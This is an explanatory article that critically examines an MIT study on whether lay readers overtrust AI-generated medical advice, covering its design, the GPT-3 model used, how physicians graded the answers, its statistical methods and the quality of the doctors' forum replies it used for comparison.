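# The MIT study on trust in AI medical advice, reported in January 2026

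## The study behind the headlines

In late January 2026, news outlets reported that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had asked 300 people to rate answers to medical questions, some from doctors and some from artificial intelligence (AI). According to the reports, the participants preferred the AI answers and trusted them even when they were inaccurate.

The study is *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, by Shruthi Shekar, Pat Pataranutaporn, Chethan Sarabu, Guillermo A. Cecchi and Pattie Maes. The journal NEJM AI published it on 13 May 2025, eight months before the headlines. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and Maes listed the MIT Media Lab as their affiliation, Sarabu listed Stanford Medicine and Cecchi listed IBM Research.

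The paper appeared only in NEJM AI, a separate journal from the New England Journal of Medicine. The NEJM Group publishes both.

### Publication history

The researchers submitted the paper in June 2023, about half a year after the release of ChatGPT. In August 2024 they posted a preprint, a version made public before journal publication, under a different title, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. NEJM AI accepted the paper in October 2024 and published it in May 2025, almost two years after submission. Press coverage came later and differed from the paper in places.

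The preprint and the published paper describe the same experiments, but the authors toned down one claim. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that low-accuracy AI answers performed much like doctors' answers, "if not more". The published abstract, which appears on the MIT Media Lab's project page of the same title, keeps the comparison but omits those three words. The published wording fits the data better, because the small advantage of the low-accuracy answers could easily be due to chance.

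In 2023 John Ayers, Adam Poliak and colleagues reported in JAMA Internal Medicine that ChatGPT wrote better and more empathetic replies to patients' questions than physicians did, but only experts had judged the replies. In their preprint, Shekar and colleagues objected that expert opinion leaves out the people who will read such answers at home without a doctor. They therefore asked whether lay readers could tell AI answers from doctors' answers, how they would rate each, and whether knowing the source would change their ratings.

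### The model that wrote the AI answers

Every AI answer in the study came from one large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system that ChatGPT runs on. An LLM learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it writes an answer by adding one such piece after another. This process does not check the answer against the facts, so a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one.

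The study used text-davinci-002, a model older than ChatGPT that OpenAI introduced as the latest version of GPT-3. Analytics India Magazine and a forum post from the time, *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*, both date its release to 15 March 2022. ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022. The MIT researchers call the model GPT-3, while Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* lists it under GPT-3.5.

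The model returned a continuation of whatever text a person or program sent it, and was not a chatbot. The researchers asked it one question and took one answer, which they list among the study's limitations because a doctor would normally ask for more context before advising anyone. According to a reply from OpenAI's side in the discussion under the company's *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities*, the model's most recent training data was from June 2021, so it could not have learned of any medical guidance issued after that.

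The model used in the study, text-davinci-002, was withdrawn well before the public heard of the research. In July 2023, a month after the researchers submitted their paper, OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it would withdraw the model on 4 January 2024. Microsoft, which offered the model through its own cloud service, set a cutoff of 14 June 2024 for customers still running it. Both dates had passed when the preprint came out. OpenAI's recommended replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, was later added to the company's *Deprecations* list, with a shutdown date of 28 September 2026.

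Shekar and colleagues argue that their findings should hold for newer models, which share the same basic architecture and training methods and still produce false statements. They add that if even an old model's weaker answers convinced people, that is a worry in itself. Newer models write at least as fluently, so there is little reason to expect lay readers to have become better at spotting their mistakes. But the argument does not cover how often newer models are wrong, because the study measured the error rate only for a model from 2022.

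### The design in outline

The researchers took 150 questions and physicians' replies from HealthTap, an online service where registered physicians answer members' health questions. The questions ranged from a football lineman's about taping his hands to a parent's about a baby's cough. GPT-3 then answered the same 150 questions, and four physicians graded its answers for accuracy. The researchers assembled 90 question-and-answer pairs: 30 with a doctor's answer, 30 with a high-accuracy AI answer and 30 with a low-accuracy AI answer. An AI answer counted as high-accuracy if at least two of the four physicians marked it as accurate and none marked it as inaccurate. Low-accuracy answers drew mostly "maybe" or "no", so they were not necessarily false. Three experiments followed, each with 100 lay participants who read ten pairs picked at random. In the first, participants guessed whether a doctor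 or an AI had written each answer. In the second, without being told the source, they judged whether each answer was valid, trustworthy and complete, and said what they would do after reading it. In the third, participants answered the same questions as in the second after being told that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI assistance. The researchers assigned these labels at random, so they were often untrue. Physicians also rated both the AI answers and the doctors' answers, with three of the original four knowing the source and six new physicians rating without that information.

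The 300 participants do not include the ten physician raters. The researchers removed participants who did not finish or who failed the screening and attention checks, leaving 98 in the first experiment, 96 in the second and 100 in the third, or 294 in all.

The participants were recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. The researchers required fluent English and an age above 18, and aimed for a balance of men and women. Of the 294 participants, 250 were under 50 and only eight were 65 or older. The study therefore has almost no data on the oldest group. Yarza Navarro-Schär points out in *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, an article for the MIT AgeLab, that older people tend to need more health information and increasingly get it from AI. The participants also only imagined being patients with the complaints in question, and the researchers acknowledge that this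 removes both a patient's own knowledge of the condition and their emotional stake in the answer.

### Terms needed to read the results

The second experiment used **blinded ratings**, which are judgements made without knowing who or what wrote the answer. A reader who knows that a doctor wrote a reply may judge it more favourably for that reason alone. The third experiment used a **source label**, a statement, true or false, about who wrote the answers. Different participants saw the same texts under different labels, so any consistent gap between the labels must come from the label and not from the writing. The four physicians who first graded the AI answers knew that a machine had written all of them, which could have made them stricter or more lenient.

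Most of the ratings use a **Likert scale**. Participants read a statement, such as "The given response is trustworthy", and pick a number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers then average the numbers for each type of answer. An average of 4 means that participants generally agreed with the statement, but it doesn't mean that they would risk their health on the answer. Two people with the same opinion may also pick different numbers.

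Suppose one type of answer averages 4.1 for trustworthiness and another 3.9. The gap might reflect a real difference, or a few generous raters might have happened to see more answers of the first type. Statisticians therefore calculate a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference. When it falls below a threshold, by convention 5%, they call the difference **statistically significant**.

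A plain comparison of averages would have misled here, because each participant rated ten answers and several participants rated each answer. The ratings come in clusters. Shekar and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for this, and in simplified form it treats each rating as a sum:

rating = average for that type of answer + leaning of that participant + leaning of that question-and-answer pair + chance

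The analysis adjusts for generous or harsh raters, and for unusually good or bad items, before comparing the three types of answer. The researchers first tested whether the three averages differed. They compared pairs only where this test found a difference, and they used a stricter standard because each extra comparison raises the chance of a false positive. With three independent comparisons at the 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

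The researchers write that participants rated low-accuracy AI answers much like doctors' answers, meaning that the difference between the ratings was not statistically significant. There may be no difference, or the study may have been too small, or the ratings too scattered, to detect one. The result therefore does not establish that the public sees the two as equal.

**Overtrust**, the word in the paper's title, means more trust in a source than its accuracy warrants. Yarza Navarro-Schär contrasts it with undertrust, in which people underuse a system that performs well, and describes the goal as calibrated trust, which matches the system's performance. On this account, the level of trust alone doesn't show whether people trust a system too much or too little.

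A reader who asks a chatbot 100 medical questions and accepts 90 of its answers may be trusting it too little or too much, depending on how many answers are right. If 95 are right, the reader is slightly too cautious and has rejected at least five good answers. If only 60 are right, the reader has overtrusted the chatbot and accepted at least 30 wrong answers. Trust can also match a chatbot's overall accuracy without protecting the reader from any particular mistake. A reader who accepts 60 of the weaker chatbot's answers at random will, on average, accept 36 right answers and 24 wrong ones.

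A study of overtrust needs a separate measure of accuracy, ideally for each answer, and the MIT study uses physicians' grades. It also needs a measure of trust, and the study's is weaker. Yarza Navarro-Schär defines trust as a readiness to depend on a system and to bear the risk of its errors. Participants who rated answers to a stranger's medical question on a website bore no risk and reported only an attitude. A high rating for an AI answer that physicians judged accurate is not overtrust, even if it is higher than the rating for a doctor's answer to a similar question, so the case for overtrust rests on what participants said about the low-accuracy answers.

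## How the answers were written and graded

### The questions and the doctors' answers

Shekar and colleagues drew the 150 HealthTap questions from six medical domains, 25 from each: prevention and risk factors, conditions and symptoms, diagnosis and tests, procedures and surgeries, medications and treatments, and recovery and wellness.

The doctors' answers were forum replies, a limited kind of medical advice. A reply to a vague question on HealthTap (2019) explained that the public forum is free and that the volunteer doctors who answer have little room for a response. HealthTap's undated help page *How do I ask an anonymous question?* says that users should keep to general health topics and take requests for a diagnosis or a treatment plan to a private consultation. It also says that the free answers are for information only.

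The study's questions included one about how to diagnose the cause of headaches that had persisted since a brain injury four years earlier, and another about whether medical marijuana would interact badly with two blood-pressure drugs and a pacemaker. The doctors who replied could not examine the patients. The study therefore compares GPT-3 with doctors who volunteered short public replies to strangers, and the doctors might have done much better with the patient in the room.

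The replies also look hastily written. The one about taping a football lineman's hands contains several misspellings and a sentence that is barely grammatical. Others open with a fragment and a colon, such as "Basics:" or "No:", which was probably a headline on the website before the researchers copied the text. The doctor who answered the headache question spent much of the reply repeating it, then recommended seeing a primary care doctor or a neurologist. GPT-3's answer was more informative. It explained that no single test settles the diagnosis and listed the examinations doctors combine to reach one.

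Shekar and colleagues used software to compare the length, emotional tone and readability of the doctors' answers and the two groups of AI answers, and found no significant differences. The doctors' answers averaged 47 words, the high-accuracy AI answers 44 and the low-accuracy ones 40. These measures are too crude to support the researchers' conclusion that language could not have distorted the comparison. Their readability score, Flesch Reading Ease, depends only on sentence length and syllables per word, so a misspelt or muddled reply can score as well as a clear, correctly spelt one.

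### The AI answers

The researchers left GPT-3 at its default settings to test the model as it came. One of these settings, the temperature, controls how randomly the model chooses each next piece of text. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the most likely piece. The study used 0.7, which lets the model sometimes pick less likely pieces, so asking the same question again could have produced a different answer and perhaps a different grade.

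Nobody can make that second try now because OpenAI has withdrawn the model. OpenAI's recommended replacement would not reproduce the original answers, because it was trained in a similar way to text-davinci-003, the successor to the model in the study.

The settings also capped each answer at 256 tokens, or roughly 190 English words. Most answers were far shorter, so the cap does not explain their brevity.

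The two sources could give very different answers, as they did to this question from a 25-year-old on HealthTap: "Will getting lung reduction surgery fix my subcutaneous emphysema?" Subcutaneous emphysema is air trapped under the skin. Emphysema of the lung is a different condition, a lasting disease in which lung tissue breaks down. Mayo Clinic's *Weekend Wellness* explains that surgeons can help some patients with severe lung emphysema by removing part of the damaged tissue so that the remaining healthy tissue works better.

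The doctor began the answer with "No" and explained that air under the skin usually comes from a collapsed lung, which is treated with a tube that drains the air from around the lung so that it can expand again. Even then, the trapped air may take days to clear. The doctor added that lung reduction is an elective operation and does not treat an acute problem like this.

GPT-3 replied in one sentence that the surgery might improve subcutaneous emphysema but that this was not guaranteed. It didn't mention a collapsed lung or a drain, and it may have confused the two conditions called emphysema. A reader without medical training could hardly notice such problems, because the sentence is clear, grammatical and suitably cautious.

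The doctor's reply is one of several the study might have used. HealthTap's *Lung surgery* page has two doctors' answers to this question and a note that six doctors "weighed in".

### What the physicians graded

Four generalist physicians from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, graded the AI answers. They knew the answers came from AI, and each received a $100 gift card. Each physician rated the difficulty of every question and graded its answer on three scales, making 600 judgements in total.

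Accuracy was the scale that mattered for the rest of the study. The physicians chose one of three grades, which the researchers later turned into points:

| Grade | What the instructions meant by it | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | All the information is accurate and up to date | 3 |
| Maybe | The information is open to debate or depends heavily on the situation | 2 |
| No | The answer includes inaccurate information | 1 |

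The second scale, strength, recorded how definite an answer was, from very passive to a single firm recommendation. The instructions noted that a wrong answer can still make a strong claim. The third scale, completeness, recorded whether the answer dealt thoroughly with the question. Shekar and colleagues added it so that omissions would not affect the accuracy grades. A physician may hesitate to call an answer accurate if it describes one treatment correctly but leaves out the alternatives. With a separate scale, the physician can grade it as accurate but incomplete.

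None of the scales the physicians used measured how harmful an answer could be. Some mistakes are harmless, and an answer without mistakes can still leave out the one symptom that should send a patient to hospital. In the preprint's abstract, the researchers nevertheless describe the advice in the low-accuracy answers as "potentially harmful", which may well be true of some of it.

The middle grade, "maybe", needs careful interpretation because sound medical advice often depends on the situation. When a parent asked about a three-month-old's cough, the forum doctor replied that things were probably fine if the baby was feeding well and behaving normally, but that trouble with feeding or breathing called for an evaluation soon. A strict grader could mark that reply "maybe" even if they found nothing wrong with it. A physician might also mark GPT-3's sentence about lung surgery "maybe", but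 for the worse reason that it is so noncommittal, while another might mark it "no" because the operation does not treat trapped air.

### The scoring rule

The researchers added up the four accuracy grades for each answer, giving a total between 4 and 12. Answers with 10 points or more counted as high-accuracy and answers with 9 or fewer as low-accuracy. The researchers' description of the groups in words (at most two "maybe" grades and no "no" for high accuracy, mostly "maybe" or worse for low) agrees with the points on most combinations of grades, but not on all of them:

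| Grades from the four physicians | Total | Group by points | Group by the description in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, Yes, Yes, Maybe | 11 | High | High |
| Yes, Yes, Maybe, Maybe | 10 | High | High |
| Yes, Yes, Yes, No | 10 | High | Neither |
| Yes, Maybe, Maybe, Maybe | 9 | Low | Low |
| Yes, Yes, Maybe, No | 9 | Low | Neither |

An answer that one physician marked "yes" and three marked "maybe" totals 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9, so it counts as low-accuracy under both versions, even though no physician found an error in it. One thought it entirely accurate, and the others thought it debatable or dependent on circumstances.

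An answer with three "yes" grades and one "no" totals 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 10, which makes it high-accuracy by points. Under the description in words, it isn't high-accuracy, because one physician found inaccurate information, but it isn't low-accuracy either, because only one of its four grades was worse than "yes". A third wording, in the supplement to the preprint, requires only two or fewer "maybe" grades and doesn't mention "no", so under that wording the answer is high-accuracy.

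The conflict matters because if three physicians overlook a mistake and the fourth catches it, the answer is wrong but the points system counts it as good. This may be the most worrying pattern of grades. The system also gives the step from "yes" to "maybe" the same weight as the step from "maybe" to "no", although the first may reflect only caution and the second means that the grader found something false. The preprint does not report how many of the 150 answers had such mixed grades. Shekar and colleagues said they would put the raw data in a public repository, which would let others count them.

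Four graders is also a small number for a rule with a sharp cut-off. The researchers acknowledged this in the preprint but did not consider it critical, since they reduced the scores to two categories. They left it out of the published paper's list of limitations. Their reasoning is weak for answers near the cut-off. If one physician changes a grade from "yes" to "maybe", a total of 10 becomes 9 and the answer moves from one group to the other. With more graders, a single grade would have less effect.

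### What "low accuracy" contains

Based on the physicians' grades, 84 of the 150 AI answers (56.0%) were in the high-accuracy group, 53 (35.3%) in a medium group and 13 (8.7%) in a poor group. For the experiments with lay participants, the researchers merged the medium and poor answers into one group of 66, which they called low-accuracy.

Despite their name, at least 17 of the 30 low-accuracy answers that participants saw must have been medium, because only 13 poor answers existed. If the researchers drew the 30 at random from the merged group of 66, the most likely mix was about six poor answers and 24 medium ones.

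Not all medium-accuracy answers were free of mistakes. Two "yes" grades, a "maybe" and a "no" total 9, the highest score outside the high-accuracy group, so a medium answer could score that high even if one physician considered it inaccurate. The physicians had reservations or disagreed among themselves about most of the low-accuracy answers that participants read, and they largely rejected a minority of them. It is therefore fair to call the group as a whole "low accuracy" but not "wrong answers".

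The researchers picked equal numbers of high-accuracy and low-accuracy AI answers for the experiments, so half of the AI answers that participants could see were low-accuracy, compared with 44% of all the answers GPT-3 had written.

The researchers sorted the AI answers by accuracy, but not the doctors' answers. Comparing participants' ratings of the high-accuracy AI answers and the doctors' answers therefore means comparing GPT-3's better answers with unselected forum replies. A like-for-like comparison would have used either all the AI answers or only the doctors' better ones.

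Some of the doctors' answers would probably have failed the same test. Three of the four physicians later graded all 150 for accuracy, and the answers averaged 8.12 out of a possible 9 points. With three graders, the researchers counted a total of 7 or more as high accuracy. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average, was 1.58. If every answer had scored between 7 and 9, it could not have been larger than about 1.0. A standard deviation of 1.58 requires at least ten answers with 6 points or fewer, which the rule classes as low-accuracy. At that minimum rate, about two of the 30 doctors' answers shown to participants would be low-accuracy.

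GPT-3 presumably did worse on difficult questions, so sorting its answers by accuracy may have put more of those questions in the low-accuracy group than in the other two groups. The physicians rated each question's difficulty, so the researchers can check this.

### Grading without knowing the source

Shekar and colleagues ran a second exercise, which they called preliminary, to find out whether knowing the source had affected the grades. Six more general physicians from the same two institutions graded answers without being told the source.

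Each of the six blinded physicians graded only one answer to each question. Three graded a set with 75 answers from doctors and 75 from GPT-3. The other three graded answers to the same questions with the sources swapped, so each of the 300 answers received three blinded grades. For comparison, three of the original four physicians also graded the doctors' answers, knowing the source, and the researchers combined those grades with the ones the same three had given the AI answers.

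The average totals, each out of a possible 9, were as follows:

| Scale | Source | Doctors' answers | AI answers | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Hidden | 8.24 | 8.11 | 0.23 |
| Accuracy | Known | 8.12 | 7.00 | below 0.001 |
| Strength | Hidden | 7.73 | 7.65 | 0.57 |
| Strength | Known | 7.60 | 7.13 | 0.003 |
| Completeness | Hidden | 7.43 | 7.23 | 0.27 |
| Completeness | Known | 7.29 | 6.29 | below 0.001 |

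The physicians' grades for AI and doctors' answers did not differ significantly on any of the three scales when the source was hidden, but the AI answers got clearly lower grades on all three when the source was known. The doctors' answers had the higher average on every scale in both exercises, so neither supports the preprint abstract's statement that experts found the AI answers more thorough and accurate.

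A general difference in strictness between the two panels cannot explain this pattern. The panels gave the doctors' answers almost the same accuracy grades, 8.24 and 8.12, but their grades for the AI answers differed by 1.1 points. When the graders knew the source, the difference between the grades for AI and doctors' answers was significantly larger for accuracy and completeness, but not for strength.

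Shekar and colleagues attribute this to physicians' bias against AI, which is plausible but not the only possible explanation. They did not randomly assign physicians to the two conditions, and the conditions differed in more than the source label. The physicians who knew the source had received an instruction sheet asking them to validate AI-generated answers, which may have led them to look for mistakes. They also saw both answers to every question, while the blinded physicians saw only one, so a less detailed AI answer could seem worse next to a doctor's fuller reply.

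The very small P-values can also mislead. The test used the 150 answers from each source as its sample, so it shows that the gap is unlikely to be due to which answers happened to be in the set. It is much weaker evidence about physicians in general, because only three graded the answers knowing their source. Two physicians who distrust AI might have created most of the gap.

A later experiment, which measured physicians' satisfaction instead, found no such effect. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five hospital physicians in Israel put 25 difficult clinical questions to three LLM tools and rated the answers. The same physicians then submitted 25 new questions and rated four answers to each without knowing the source. Trained researchers had produced three of the answers with the LLM tools and written the fourth themselves. The physicians' median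 satisfaction with the LLM answers was 4 out of 5 in both stages (P = 0.90).

This weakens the idea that doctors always rate answers lower when they know AI wrote them. But the physicians in the first stage had queried the tools themselves, up to ten times per case, and may have liked the answers more because they had steered them. That could have hidden a tendency to rate answers lower when they were labeled as AI.

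Ben Shitrit and colleagues checked whether the sources cited in the answers were real and relevant, and found that the physicians' satisfaction had no correlation with either. They did not measure clinical accuracy. A physician's approval is therefore an uncertain guide to an answer's quality, so blinded grades call for caution too. The six blinded physicians in the MIT study may have been fairer to GPT-3, or they may have read less suspiciously and missed real errors. Nobody checked the answers against clinical guidelines, so the study cannot show which panel graded more accurately.

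### How blinding affects the low-accuracy label

The researchers did not sort the answers again after the blinded exercise, so the low-accuracy label rests entirely on the first, unblinded grading.

A different panel could have classified many answers differently. When graders knew the source, the average AI answer scored 7.00 out of 9, equivalent to 9.3 on the 12-point scale for four graders and below the cut-off of 10. When the source was hidden, the average was 8.11, equivalent to 10.8 and above the cut-off. If blinded physicians had done the original sorting, the low-accuracy group would probably have been much smaller than 66 answers. The 44% figure is a poor estimate of GPT-3's error rate for this reason, and also because it includes medium-accuracy answers.

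The ranking among the AI answers is more reliable. The four physicians knew that an AI had written all 150, so this knowledge alone cannot explain why one answer earned 12 points and another 6. The high-accuracy group should still be better on average than the low-accuracy group, unless the physicians were more suspicious of some answers for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Participants' ratings can therefore show whether lay readers notice a difference in quality that physicians noticed. The ratings are weaker evidence that lay readers trust false advice, because that depends on how many of the 30 low-accuracy answers were actually false. The answers with 9 points are the most doubtful, since one more point from one physician would have moved each of them into the high-accuracy group.

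## Ratings with the source hidden

### Guessing who wrote the answer

In the first experiment, 98 participants each read ten question-and-answer pairs and guessed whether a doctor or an "AI text generator" had written each answer. Their guesses were about as accurate as chance. They were right for 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of the high-accuracy AI answers and 50% of the low-accuracy ones.

A high score on one type of answer would not have shown skill at identifying the source, because someone who always guesses "doctor" gets every doctor's answer right and every AI answer wrong. The MIT participants had no such habit, since they attributed half of the doctors' answers and about half of the AI answers to a doctor. By contrast, in *Rethinking Pediatric Asthma Education Through Large Language Model Generation and Simplification*, a randomized study from August 2026, about 81% of readers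 given expert-written material identified its source correctly, but only 7% of those given AI-written material did. Most of them apparently assumed that an expert had written whatever they were given.

Shekar and colleagues report a P-value of 0.65 for this task, but the evidence that participants were guessing is their success rates. The P-value comes from a test that compared those rates across the three types of answer, so it would also have been high if everyone had been right 80% of the time on all three. Participants made about 980 guesses, or about 330 for each type, which gives each rate a margin of error of at least five or six percentage points. They may have had a slight ability to tell the sources apart, but not enough to be useful.

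After each guess, participants rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5:

| Type of answer | Guessed correctly | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | P-value for the difference in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' answers | 50% | 3.94 | 3.98 | 0.68 |
| High-accuracy AI answers | 53% | 3.78 | 3.77 | 0.93 |
| Low-accuracy AI answers | 50% | 3.94 | 4.02 | 0.95 |

These averages come from the preprint's statistical supplement. The preprint's main text gives 3.94 instead of 3.78 for correct guesses about high-accuracy answers, but a P-value of 0.93 fits 3.78 better. With either figure, participants felt fairly sure of their guesses and were no surer when they were right, so their sense of having spotted a machine was not a useful warning.

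People can recognise AI answers easily under other conditions. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a 2025 comparison of physicians and ChatGPT on questions about drug treatment, evaluators at three levels of expertise recognised between 98.6% and 100% of the chatbot's answers. Length may have been a clue, because the chatbot's median answer was 186 words long and the physicians' was 77. Participants in the MIT study lacked that clue because GPT-3's answers were about as short as the forum doctors' replies. In *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) deliberately removed it by asking ChatGPT to use roughly as many words as the human reply.

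Lay volunteers also did poorly at identifying the source in *Physician vs. AI-generated messages in urology*, a December 2024 study. They were right 59% of the time. Four urologists and two chatbots had supplied the answers, so a volunteer who always said "urologist" would have been right 67% of the time.

### Ratings of the high-accuracy AI answers

The second experiment had 96 new participants, who were not asked about the source of the answers or told that AI might have written them. The table compares their ratings of the doctors' answers and the high-accuracy AI answers, with standard deviations in brackets.

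| What participants judged | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Gap in standard deviations | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understand the response | 3.97 (1.21) | 4.58 (0.73) | 0.61 | below 0.0001 |
| The response is valid (yes or no) | 81% yes | 95% yes | | 0.011 |
| The response is trustworthy | 3.85 (1.13) | 4.26 (0.86) | 0.41 | 0.005 |
| The response is complete and satisfactory | 3.55 (1.33) | 4.03 (1.11) | 0.39 | 0.004 |

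Participants preferred the AI answers on all four measures, and every difference was statistically significant. They rated the low-accuracy AI answers significantly higher than the doctors' answers only on understanding.

A P-value does not measure the size of a difference. For trust, the averages are 4.26 − 3.85 = 0.41 points apart. Dividing by the typical spread of the ratings gives a measure that is comparable across scales:

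typical spread = √((1.13² + 0.86²) / 2) ≈ 1.00

gap = 0.41 / 1.00 ≈ 0.4 standard deviations

The gap of 0.4 standard deviations falls between what psychologists commonly treat as a small difference (0.2) and a medium one (0.5). If one trust rating for an AI answer and one for a doctor's answer were drawn at random, the AI answer's rating would be higher about 61% of the time, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no difference. The preference is real but modest, and many doctors' answers were trusted more than many AI answers. Both averages are close to 4, so participants did not distrust the doctors' answers.

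The ratings of the doctors' answers varied more on every scale in the table, as one would expect if most of the forum replies were fine and a minority were bad enough to pull the average down. The responses to the validity question are consistent with this, since participants rejected 19% of the doctors' answers and 5% of the AI ones. However, the questionnaire did not define "valid", so participants could have rejected a reply because it seemed wrong or because it did not address the question.

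Part of the gap arises because the researchers had set aside GPT-3's weaker answers but not the doctors'. Weighting the two groups of AI answers by their shares of the original 150 (84 high-accuracy and 66 low-accuracy) lowers the average trust rating for AI answers from 4.26 to about 4.17, and their lead over the doctors' answers from 0.41 to about 0.32 points. GPT-3 would still be ahead, but this is the fairer estimate of how it compared with the forum doctors.

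### What participants said they would do

The participants' preference was weaker when they considered what to do next:

| What participants would do after reading the response | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | P-value across all three types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for additional information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 0.10 |
| Follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 0.094 |
| Seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 0.26 |

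None of these differences was statistically significant. Ratings for following the advice were almost 0.3 standard deviations higher for the AI answers, so a larger study might have found a significant difference. The researchers can conclude that participants trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more, but not that they were more willing to act on them.

Each of these three questions began with the instruction "Imagine you are asking your doctor this question." Participants answered them for every pair, so from the second pair onwards they had already read that instruction when they rated trustworthiness. Many probably pictured a doctor as the author of everything they read, even though the source was hidden. The second experiment is a good test of how people rate the text of an answer, but a weaker guide to how they would rate the same text in a chatbot.

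The study also cannot show whether people's suspicions about the source were related to their trust in the answers, because one group guessed the source and another rated the answers. In the urology study, the same volunteers did both. They preferred the chatbots' answers overall but gave higher marks for features and tone to the answers they believed were human.

### Why the analysis needs a mixed-effects model

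The 96 participants gave about 960 ratings for each question on the form, or 320 for each type of answer. Each of the 90 answers received about 8 to 12 of these ratings.

Treating the 960 ratings as separate pieces of evidence would be a mistake. If ten people read one muddled reply and all distrust it, the researchers have very good evidence about that reply but only one example of a doctor's answer that failed to earn trust.

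Shekar and colleagues therefore used a linear mixed-effects model, the method behind the sum of leanings described earlier. It is called "mixed" because it combines fixed and random effects. The type of answer is a fixed effect because the researchers want to compare these three types in particular. Participants and question-and-answer pairs are random effects because the researchers treat them as samples from a larger population of people and answers. The model compares the gap between the types with the variation among people and among answers, as well as with the scatter of single ratings.

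In the trust ratings, differences between participants and between question-and-answer pairs made up a large share, about 40%, of the variation that remained after accounting for the type of answer. A simple test that treated every rating as independent would give a P-value of less than one in a million for the trust gap. The mixed-effects model gives 0.005, which is much weaker but still strong evidence. That P-value implies that the true gap could plausibly be between about 0.15 and 0.65 points, which ranges from a difference few people would care about to a considerable one.

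The model relies on differences between individual questions roughly cancelling out within each type of answer, so it cannot correct for a systematic difference between the sets of answers. If the doctors' answers addressed harder questions than the AI answers, the analysis would wrongly attribute the effect of those questions to the author.

### Did the three sets use different questions?

The high-accuracy and low-accuracy AI answers belonged to different questions, because GPT-3 answered each question once and each answer fell into one group. The doctors' answers may have shared some questions with the AI answers. The preprint describes three sets of "30 distinct pairs", which could mean 90 different questions or only that no question appeared twice within a set. If the researchers drew the doctors' 30 questions at random from all 150, about 12 of them would also have appeared with an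 AI answer.

Either way, most of the comparison is between answers to different questions, and the high-accuracy AI answers may have belonged to easier ones.

The researchers argue that the questions did not cause the differences, because participants understood them about equally well in all three sets. In the second experiment, the average score for understanding the question was 3.98 with doctors' answers and 4.07 with high-accuracy AI answers (P = 0.43 across the three sets). But questions that are equally easy to understand can differ in how hard they are to answer. A parent's question about when to worry about a baby's cough and a question about whether an operation will cure trapped air under the skin are both easy to understand, but the second takes more specialised knowledge to answer.

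The researchers could have made a better comparison, since they had both a doctor's reply and a GPT-3 answer to each of the 150 questions. If they had shown some participants the doctor's replies and others GPT-3's answers, any difference in the ratings would have come from the answers.

### Length, tone and readability

Longer answers often seem more thorough. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review from July 2026, found that LLM answers tended to be longer than physicians' answers and that raters often judged them more complete. Length probably doesn't explain the ratings in the MIT study, because the average doctor's answer was slightly longer than the average AI answer.

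Tone does not explain much either. The researchers measured it with VADER, a program designed for social media posts, which scores text from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). The doctors' answers averaged 0.03 and the high-accuracy AI answers −0.13, so the answers participants preferred were, if anything, slightly more negative.

On the Flesch readability scale, a higher number means an easier text, and anything below 30 counts as very difficult. The doctors' answers averaged 24.6 and the high-accuracy AI answers 20.8. Participants nevertheless said they understood the AI answers much better, so the formula evidently doesn't measure whatever made the difference. Participants in the first experiment also reported better understanding of the high-accuracy AI answers, by 4.53 to 4.32.

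The language tests are also weaker because the researchers seem to have compared all 300 texts they collected, not just the 90 answers that participants read. The P-value reported for tone, 0.107, follows from the published averages and spreads if the test covered all 300 (150 by doctors, 84 high-accuracy and 66 low-accuracy). With 30 texts of each type, it would have been about 0.45. The 90 answers may have differed in length or readability even if the full collection did not.

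### Hasty writing and a character limit

The original forum pages suggest a simpler reason why the doctors' answers were hard to follow. HealthTap's chief executive, Ron Gutman, told InformationWeek's *Ask A Doctor* that the site limited replies to 400 characters so that patients would have to visit a physician to find out more. Participants therefore rated the completeness of answers that the site had deliberately kept short.

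The length limit is visible in some of the answers. When Wint (2013), a hand surgeon, answered the football lineman's question about taping, the first post stopped at about 400 characters and a second one began with "Continuing". The study joined the two into one answer. Alvis (2016), replying to the question about marijuana, blood-pressure drugs and a pacemaker, also used almost exactly 400 characters. Alvis left out small words to save space and ended with "though zero basis to believe healthy". More than half of the reply corrects the questioner's idea of what a pacemaker does.

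GPT-3 had room for nearly three times as much text and wrote in complete sentences. In answer to the pacemaker question, it wrote that little research existed and recommended speaking to a healthcare provider before using marijuana. The doctor had written that no trial data existed. The two answers hardly differ on the evidence for an interaction, but a lay reader will find GPT-3's much easier to follow and may not see why the doctor spends so long on pacemakers.

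Doctors also used abbreviations without explaining them. Chizea (2018) told the patient with headaches to see the "PCP" (primary care physician), and the doctor who answered the question about the coughing baby mentioned "RSV" (a common respiratory virus). A readability formula based on syllables treats such abbreviations as short, easy words.

Where spelling mistakes occurred, they could account for a good part of the trust gap. In *Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties*, Witchel, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked 100 adults in the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific like the MIT participants, to rate short texts about multiple sclerosis in the style of forum posts. The texts contained no spelling errors, two or five, and were otherwise unchanged. On a scale from 0 to 100, two errors lowered the average trust rating by 5.9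 points and five lowered it by 13.5.

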